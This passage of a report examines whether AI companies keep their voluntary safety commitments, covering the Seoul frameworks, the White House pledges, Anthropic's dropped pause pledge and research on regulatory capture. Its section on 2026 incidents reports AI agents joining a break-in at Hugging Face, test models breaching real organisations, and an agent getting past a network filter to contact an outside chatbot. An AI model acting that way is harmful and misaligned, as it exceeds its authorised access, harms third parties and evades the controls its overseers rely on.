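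The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test soon after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded each company's written policy and, where there was evidence, how the company had carried it out. On 19 February 2025 the group announced that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta had published a framework by then, so a company could pass METR's count and still fall short on the tracker. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, and some of the documents were only days old. The group also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

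### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison of the twelve documents makes it possible to check them, roughly, against the Seoul text.

| Element | Seoul paragraph | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | II | 9 |
| Safeguards for released models | III | 12 |
| Security for model weights | III | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 |

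Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic had the reverse. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contained thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. By this measure, six of the 20 signatories had the central promise of paragraphs II and IV in writing at the end of 2025.

This figure may slightly understate compliance, because the Seoul text does not require thresholds to be based on capability. It may also overstate compliance, because METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a weak condition counts as much as a strict one.

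In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or worked at the research group SaferAI, tried to measure how strong the wording was. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

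A low score here does not prove that a company broke a promise. No company promised at Seoul to match a nuclear power station, and an industry that has had decades of accidents knows more about what to measure. But immature science explains only some of the gaps. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere among its peers would score 51%. It would score only 28% on analysing risk, where the science is hardest, but 75% on risk governance (who decides, who checks and who reports to the board), where the median was 20%. Appointing an executive responsible for risk requires no scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic documented a similar position.

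Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. The frameworks leave companies so much discretion that an outsider often cannot predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the best attempt to compare promises with conduct, though it covers an earlier set of promises. It examines the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple the following July.

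The eight commitments covered subjects such as red teaming, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI-made images. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For each company and indicator, they looked for documents the company had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their own reading. A company got one point if a document showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

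OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership may help, but the members are also the richest developers and had the most reason to do the work anyway.

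The results varied a great deal between commitments:

- On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower one.)
- On rewarding outsiders who report flaws, eight companies scored zero and the average was 34%.
- On labelling audio and images, the average was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Among the eight that did make them, it was 84%.
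- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the American safety institute.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off date. The commitments also covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, while the researchers scored each company's flagship model, whether or not the commitments covered it.

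Other choices favoured the companies. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A score also cannot show that a promise changed anything, since a company such as OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly if it had never signed.

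Wang and colleagues also checked some of the companies' own claims of success. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who find flaws, but did not specify that its scheme covered AI systems. Meta counted its published model documentation as information sharing, but the researchers required more than public disclosure. These disagreements come partly from vague wording. The commitments don't define how much "advancing privacy" is enough, so each company could decide for itself that it had done it. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what counts as completion and require companies to report on it.

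### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on it. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such pledge.

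Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will at least maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests, on its own. Stronger measures, including security good enough to resist state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally.

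An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a model. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, and it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and it will delay until it can make it too. The appendix requires no delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case.

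Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues in its policy that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

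Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had expected a crossed threshold to be a clear warning that would persuade governments and competitors to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before the slower laboratory trials ended. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

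Williams and Freund also argue that a company that has to pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it, so removing the pause may lead to more honest reports about risk. They were critical of the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably, largely because of two additions. Anthropic must now publish a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. They note that Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

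#### Whether this broke the Seoul promise

Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, a company agrees to continue with a model only if the remaining risk is below its threshold. Anthropic's new policy doesn't include this commitment. Instead, Anthropic promises to explain its reasoning, and it leaves itself room to proceed in a dangerous race on the grounds that stopping alone would do no good.

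In Anthropic's defence, the Seoul text also lets companies change their approaches if they publish the change and their reasons, and this explicitly covers the approaches in all eight paragraphs, including the fourth. Anthropic published both at length. But the clause justifies such changes by "the evolving state of the science". Anthropic's difficulty with biological tests fits that description, but its fear of being overtaken does not, because it already had competitors in May 2024. The clause also applies only to approaches to meeting an outcome, here that companies manage the risks of their models effectively. A new method of measuring danger is plainly such an approach, but removing the obligation to stop looks more like a change to the promise itself.

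The most defensible conclusion is that Anthropic followed the procedure for changing its framework and no longer has the commitment that paragraph IV describes. That is different from releasing a model that violated the old policy. According to the new policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses and others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen".

Critics reply that the timing makes matters worse. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the pledge openly to either keeping it and pausing or keeping it and using an exception to avoid pausing. But Anthropic could also have waited until a pause was due. The pledge would have been little burden until then, and an actual pause, as Williams and Freund point out, might have alarmed governments into acting.

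People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. The 2023 version of its policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, had a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself. A commenter on the piece recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. That is one person's memory of private conversations,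 though Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic gave this impression and did not correct it.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. That goes too far, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and credits the old policy with pushing it to build them. But withdrawing its pledge to stop made promises about future conduct less credible. Such a pledge matters most when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it because the sacrifice had come to look too large.

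The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases citing competitors. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and Axios notes that several of the seven reviewers who graded the companies share its concerns, so the low grades call for some caution. The changes in the companies' documents are easier to verify, but checking them requires knowing which version applied on which day. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists a fourth.

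### The breaches and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

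It is hard to say which promise these incidents broke. The companies were testing dangerous capabilities, as they had promised to do. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should assess risks during training only "as appropriate", and no commitment specifically covers keeping an agent inside its test environment. Most published promises concern what users might do with a released model, while the victims here had no connection with any release. The strongest criticism is that companies failed to assess the risks of their own internal work. The Future of Life Institute had made this point about OpenAI before the attack became public, recommending that it evaluate such risks before, rather than after, using a model widely inside the company.

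The same months also provide the best evidence that companies sometimes keep their word. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model's capabilities reach the level it calls Critical. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of hacking ability in a model called Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The pause was roughly what the framework required. OpenAI also stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

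Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

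No law required these decisions. A company that cared only about speed would not have cancelled a product weeks before its launch, so voluntary restraint is not always empty. But the companies also faced outside pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and lawsuits and official investigations followed. California could already penalise large developers for departing from their frameworks. The US government had shown that it could stop a release. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch. When a developer pauses under these conditions, outsiders cannot tell from the pause alone whether it is keeping a promise, limiting its legal exposure or trying to avoid an order.

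The companies also decided when each pause would end and whether their new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began to release it two days later, with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI itself judged that they were.

Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping its voluntary promises. In February it dropped its pledge to pause, but in August it paused some of its work. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to what it would do six months later. The pause was a welcome surprise, but the public cannot plan around unexpected decisions like this one.

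### Why a company may break a promise it wants everyone to keep

Good intentions may not be enough to make companies keep their promises, as a simple game shows. Suppose two companies have each promised to spend several months testing every new model. Each would like both to keep the promise, but each would gain customers by skipping the tests while the other waits. The invented numbers below show what one company earns, depending on what its rival does.

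| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Company breaks the promise | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps its promise, the company earns 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks its promise, the company earns 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. The company therefore earns 1 more by breaking its promise whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both break their promises and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring a company that its rival will keep its promise doesn't solve the problem, because the company still earns more by breaking its own.

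A penalty can change the result. If the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, breaking the promise costs *p* × *F* on average. Keeping it pays only if

*p* × *F* > 1.

With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4 to deter cheating, which is more than a company can earn in this game even if it is the only one to cheat. If outside inspectors raised the chance to 50%, a penalty above 2 would be enough.

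Companies have reason to keep a promise only if both the chance of detection and the penalty for breaking it are large enough. Few outsiders can see how well a company guards its model weights, so a broken promise about security is unlikely to be detected. Everyone can see whether a company has published a framework, yet eight of the Seoul signatories had not done so because there was almost no penalty. Companies also lose less trust when they openly retreat from a promise than when they are caught secretly breaking it. Anthropic lost some trust in February 2026, but it would probably have lost far more if somebody had caught it violating a pledge still in force.

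Companies can penalize a broken promise without a fine, by no longer keeping their own promises. Suppose the two companies interact repeatedly and each stops keeping its promises once the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so keeping the promise is better for any company that values the next round at more than a third of the present one. This works only if cheating is detected, and it works badly if a company believes that a lead of a few months could decide the race permanently.

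Now suppose that mutual restraint is worth 5 to each company instead of 3, with the other numbers unchanged. Perhaps customers have become willing to pay for well-tested models, or the companies have realised that one disaster would ruin them all. If its rival keeps the promise, a company now does better to keep it too, earning 5 instead of 4. If the rival cheats, the company still does better to cheat, earning 1 instead of 0.

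In this second game, each company needs confidence that the other will keep its promise. If *q* is the chance that the rival does, keeping yields 5*q* on average and breaking yields 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so keeping is better whenever *q* is more than one half. A shared promise can be enough without fines if each company can see that the other is carrying it out, which is a good reason to let trusted outsiders inspect both.

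Anthropic's new policy fits the second game fairly well, because it commits the company to matching competitors that show strong evidence of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI's statements endorsing the option of slowing or pausing development fit it too. According to the Future of Life Institute, such a pause would begin only if several well-resourced companies in both the United States and China stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. These conditions are reasonable if the companies would prefer to stop together. But a company in the first game could make the same offer without giving anything up, knowing that nobody would ever meet the conditions, so it is impossible to tell from the statements alone which game the companies are playing. The institute also points out that the statements do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

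Assurance becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If one company breaking its promise spoils the result for everyone, a company with seven rivals needs all seven to keep their word. Even if each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all seven will is only 48%, just below the 50% that restraint requires.

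## What regulatory capture means and how it can be shown

The companies that would pay penalties for breaking safety rules also advise the legislators who set those penalties, employ many of the experts and fund much of the research. Critics often call the result regulatory capture, in which an industry's own efforts shift regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, but this is hard to prove.

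### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Much of the theory comes from *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, though he allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

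Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Control over entry can be worth more than money. American oil refiners had obtained import limits that cost the public at least $5 billion a year. They would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, except that they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery that opened, which the import limits let them avoid.

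Consumers greatly outnumber refiners but still lose, because each consumer loses only a little and has hardly any reason to study oil quotas, while each refiner has a lot at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups can act together more easily.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he expected railways to fight them hardest where rail journeys were short. States tended to allow heavier trucks where rail journeys were longer, and also where farmers owned more trucks and the roads were better. The pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show what the railways did to influence the limits.

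He later defended this reasoning, writing that researchers should deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects. But every law helps some people more than others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find them.

### What a charge of capture has to show

Two Harvard professors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposed a stricter test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

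1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could challenge and disprove.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Accusers often skip the third step and point to a motive instead, but almost every company wants rules that suit it. Showing that a company benefits is not enough either, since a rule may help an industry by accident or as a side effect of protecting the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false charges are far more common. Their concern is reasonable, but companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public, and private conversations leave few records, so a company may have had that intent even if researchers find no proof of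 it.

Few famous cases pass the test. American airline regulation, one of Stigler's examples, comes closest. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. In 1975 a Justice Department official told Congress that regulators of this kind had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of what the airlines themselves did "elusive".

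Another well-known claim of regulatory capture turned out to lack evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which later writers took as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no evidence of improper influence by the broadcasters. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

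Describing the public interest is also hard. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer it from the statutes a legislature has passed, then check whether policy has drifted from them. This method works well when companies may have captured an agency, but badly for AI, where critics often claim that companies influenced the statute itself. Researchers then need another standard, such as the number of serious accidents the law would prevent.

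### Lobbying, advice and agreement

If a draft law gives developers three days to report a serious incident and a company asks for thirty, the company is lobbying, whether or not legislators agree.

If the company then shows that its engineers usually need ten days to find out what went wrong, it is giving the legislators advice they may need. They might check the claim with independent security experts and settle on ten days. In that case they agree with the company on the merits, and the law may be better for it, even though the company got part of what it wanted.

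Now suppose the company's records show that it can usually explain an incident within two days. The company hides those records, and the legislators allow thirty days, leaving other companies exposed to the same attack for a month. That would meet all three parts of the test. From the outside, though, it looks much like the previous case, because in both a company asked for more time and got it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what evidence the legislators saw and what the company withheld.

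Writers disagree about whether capture includes corruption. *Regulatory Capture*, a law-journal article on the sources of capture and solutions to it, excludes bribes and promises of a later job, because a regulator can be captured without doing anything illicit. Other researchers count job offers as a channel of capture. Two studies of the same events could therefore report different amounts of capture.

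### Weaker rules and higher barriers

Stigler mainly worried that companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a nearly opposite complaint about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader criticised the agency for presuming that almost all manufacturers would put the public interest before profit.

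Carpenter and Moss call this second kind "corrosive capture". Companies may get a rule repealed, narrowed or left unenforced. They may also seek pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss suspect that companies now weaken rules more often than they build barriers to entry, partly because an industry can agree more easily on weakening rules. Every company in it can gain from the lower costs, but a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others.

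In the incident-reporting example, the company that wants thirty days to report is trying to weaken the rule. A company that wanted a barrier against competitors might instead support the three-day deadline and ask legislators to also require each company to staff a reporting office day and night, which a small rival could not afford.

A rule can also burden small firms without any capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) notes that drug trials and the American banking rules of 2010 both cost small firms relatively more, even though such rules may do more good than harm overall. A rule's effect on small AI developers is therefore weak evidence of what the large ones intended.

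How much capture matters depends on what remains of the rule's benefits. Moss and Carpenter put this in a short formula. Let *B* be the benefit of a regulation, *K* its cost and *C* the loss from capture. If any positive net benefit makes a rule worth having, it is worth keeping as long as

*B* − *K* − *C* > 0.

If a rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $30 million to comply with, the public gains $70 million. If companies weaken the rule and $50 million of the benefit disappears, the public still gains $20 million, which Moss and Carpenter call weak capture. If $80 million disappears, the rule costs $10 million more than it is worth, which they call strong capture.

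They believe weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so finding some industry influence is usually a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it. Even strong capture may not justify abolition. When companies have weakened a safety rule until it is useless, repealing it may give them the rest of what they wanted, and a new rule or agency would be a better remedy.

### Capture through information and shared culture

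Regulators can end up serving an industry without being bribed or threatened, because much of what they know comes from the companies. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who found that decisions on very complex subjects may seem to favour industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest, because they need specialised information that only the businesses have. The outcome may still be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

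Dependence on company information is therefore a weakness, but it does not amount to capture. A company can exploit this weakness by showing officials only the tests its model passed. More subtly, it might tell them a great deal about whether its model helps with biological weapons and very little about how the model affects workers, so that they discuss only the first subject.

Culture influences what officials believe. James Kwak, another contributor to the book by Carpenter and Moss, describes regulators who have absorbed an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they think advancing the industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. An official who spends every week with engineers from the leading laboratories might, sincerely and without being paid, start to judge a safety rule by how little it delays the next model.

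Cultural capture is especially hard to prove because officials and engineers may sincerely agree after seeing the same good evidence. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to it as to other kinds of capture, so an accuser still has to show that the shared belief harmed the public and that companies deliberately set out to spread it.

### Seventeen interviews about influence in Washington

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how companies try to influence American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics or researchers, six with people from American civil society (including think tanks and a foundation), and four with European or British experts. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 experts took part. None of them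 worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they do not require proof of intent. The table lists the channels that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies publish their own safety policies, which become a default for regulation |
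| Advocacy | 13 | Company representatives meet officials in private or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Universities depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles or co-host media events |

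Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. The experts were more worried about companies framing the debate than buying votes.

Interviewees named two sets of voluntary promises, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023, as examples of agenda-setting. One thought that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Three American states later required safety frameworks, which supports this view. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and a legislature may copy a company's idea because it is a good one.

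One former congressional staffer described a cryptocurrency exchange that hired former senior officials who knew a great deal about preventing cybercrime, then sent them to a hearing. They mixed useful information with points that served the company's goals. A legislator with no expert of her own would find it hard to separate the two.

The interviewees mostly feared too little regulation: no law at all, weak duties, exemptions for particular companies, or reliance on self-regulation. Some worried that a law might stress certain goals and neglect others, or that officials would not enforce it. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. Most interviewees did not think regulatory capture had occurred in the United States at that point, although many worried about the industry's influence.

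The interviews are good evidence of what informed people saw, including private meetings that leave no public record. The counts are less informative than they look, because the interviewer showed each expert a prepared list of channels and asked which were most relevant, so a high count may partly reflect what was on the list. The counts also measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed a law.

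The experts did not agree on the goals of regulation. They named 14, from preventing harm to competitiveness, and the only one with wide support was preventing harm, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Without some agreement on the public interest, two researchers could look at the same law and disagree about whether industry had captured it.

### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for capture in 100 press articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, partly from earlier research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and found 249 instances. The list covers direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

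Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that a group of experts had collected while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters articles with titles containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulat*", and chose 181 of these by hand. They then sampled 75 of the 181, spread across three periods.

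Two members of the team read each article separately and noted the mechanisms they saw, the arguments used to justify them and the passages that supported each label. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left the 249 instances.

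Discussion can correct mistakes, such as a passage that one reader missed. But such low initial agreement suggests that another team, given the same articles and list, might reach quite a different total.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. The researchers found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, though neither figure measures how often companies lobby. For the revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, the figures were 24% and 5%. The experts had chosen articles for their relevance to capture, so their collection was bound to contain more of it.

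A harder problem is that the list includes conduct that may not be capture, such as breaking existing laws, exaggerating what AI can do and "government adopting industry framing". A company that violates copyright may deserve punishment, but it hasn't influenced regulation by doing so. And a government might adopt an industry's argument because it found the argument convincing, not because it had been captured.

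The study is more useful as a record of arguments. Almost half the articles contained an argument that could justify looser rules. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it creates red tape, in 15. Someone following a new bill could watch for these arguments and check who used them first.

Birhane and colleagues state that their work is descriptive and doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that it reveals the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the matter as an emergency. Their design doesn't support the claim about depth. Press reports can show that a company met a minister who later repeated its words. To show an effect on the law, a researcher would have to trace a clause from draft to statute, find out who asked for each change, and ask whether legislators would have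 made it anyway.

### The test applied to one white paper

Company staff contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that defined frontier AI by its potential danger and recommended regulation of their own industry. Eight of its 24 contributors listed a company or a company's research arm among their affiliations. Four listed OpenAI, two listed Google DeepMind, and one each listed Microsoft and Cohere For AI. A ninth was an OpenAI contractor at the time.

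Company staff also had senior roles in the work. Two of the three people credited with the fullest contribution, which included writing, research and setting the paper's direction, worked at OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest, and Anderljung and colleagues disclosed the affiliations on the first page. Whether this was capture depends on the three-part test.

On the paper's account, the public interest lies in reducing severe risks to public safety without stifling innovation. A critic could object that this leaves out competition, or harms that AI is already causing. Either objection could be a starting point for showing capture, if the critic explains what a better policy would contain. The paper does recommend that governments address present harms through other policies.

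A white paper does not change the law, so a critic alleging capture has to find a later statute that was worse for the public because of the paper. The paper's strongest option was to require a licence to release frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. None of the laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires one. The paper also recommended that outside experts examine models, but California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use such experts. If capture means a barrier to entry, the licence was the most obvious barrier, and it never became law. Capture can also mean weak rules, and on these points the law is weaker than what the company staff had helped to propose, but somebody else may have weakened it.

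The employees helped to write the paper, but what their companies intended is less clear. The employees' involvement did not imply their employers' endorsement, and 15 of the contributors had no listed tie to a developer. An internal message telling staff to promote licences to hold back smaller rivals would be strong evidence of intent, as would early drafts in which company staff had crossed out stricter proposals. It would also help to know whether the companies privately opposed what their employees had publicly recommended.

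On this evidence, the paper doesn't meet the test for capture. It does show that companies took part in the discussion early, while its terms were still open, which Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting. Readers have good reason to look for recommendations that company staff would have found awkward to make. But the proposals could still be sound, and it would be equally careless to accept or reject them because of who wrote them.

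### Remedies and what they cost

Officials can guard against undue influence without first proving capture, much as a court removes a judge who owns shares in one of the parties. Moss and Carpenter point out that American agencies already have several defences, including judicial review and public comment periods for draft rules. Most further proposals for AI would restrict who may make decisions or give officials and the public better sources of information.

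Conflict-of-interest rules would make officials and advisers declare their ties to AI companies, sell shares or stay out of certain decisions. Birhane and colleagues would extend such declarations to conferences and journals that publish work on AI's effects on society. Declaring a tie is easy, but excluding everyone who has one would remove much of the field's expertise, because companies have funded or employed so many of the specialists. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a tie to Google DeepMind. A large percentage had. A ban would therefore have excluded many of the industry's best-informed critics. Requiring officials to sell their shares, as the co-founder of Britain's AI Safety Institute did with his stake in Anthropic, removes the clearest financial interest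 while keeping their knowledge available.

Limits on moves between government and industry are usually waiting periods. An official who wrote rules for frontier models might have to wait a year or two before working for a company that builds them. This reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but it also makes public service less attractive to engineers who plan to return to a laboratory after two years in government, and governments already struggle to match the laboratories' pay. A long ban for every employee would probably do more harm than good. A shorter ban for the few people who draft rules or decide on penalties would lose less expertise and still cover the decisions that matter most to companies.

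Disclosure would reveal who met whom, who paid for research and which company proposed which change to a bill. It would help researchers with the hardest part of the test, which is linking a company's action to a change in policy. It excludes nobody, but officials have to keep the records and someone has to read them. Small organisations may find the paperwork harder than large companies do. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings with legislators would help only slightly, and another had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. Companies might also move sensitive conversations to settings that the rules don't cover.

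Public technical capacity means giving governments their own specialists, computers and tests, so that they can check what companies tell them. Wei and colleagues suggest measures including full funding for NIST. Unlike a hiring ban, this remedy adds expertise rather than removing it, but it is expensive, and a government that needs experienced people quickly will recruit many of them from the industry, whose assumptions they may bring with them. Some companies have helped to fund technical staff in Congress, and one interviewee thought that having more such staff made extreme forms of regulation less likely. That might reflect better judgement or the funders' influence. Paying the staff with public money would remove that doubt.

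Kwak proposed a cheaper measure, which is to appoint a devil's advocate inside an agency to argue against the prevailing view. If everyone else agreed that a safety test would delay innovation too much, this person would have to make the case for the test. The post would achieve little if colleagues treated it as a formality, so the agency might require them to answer each objection in writing.

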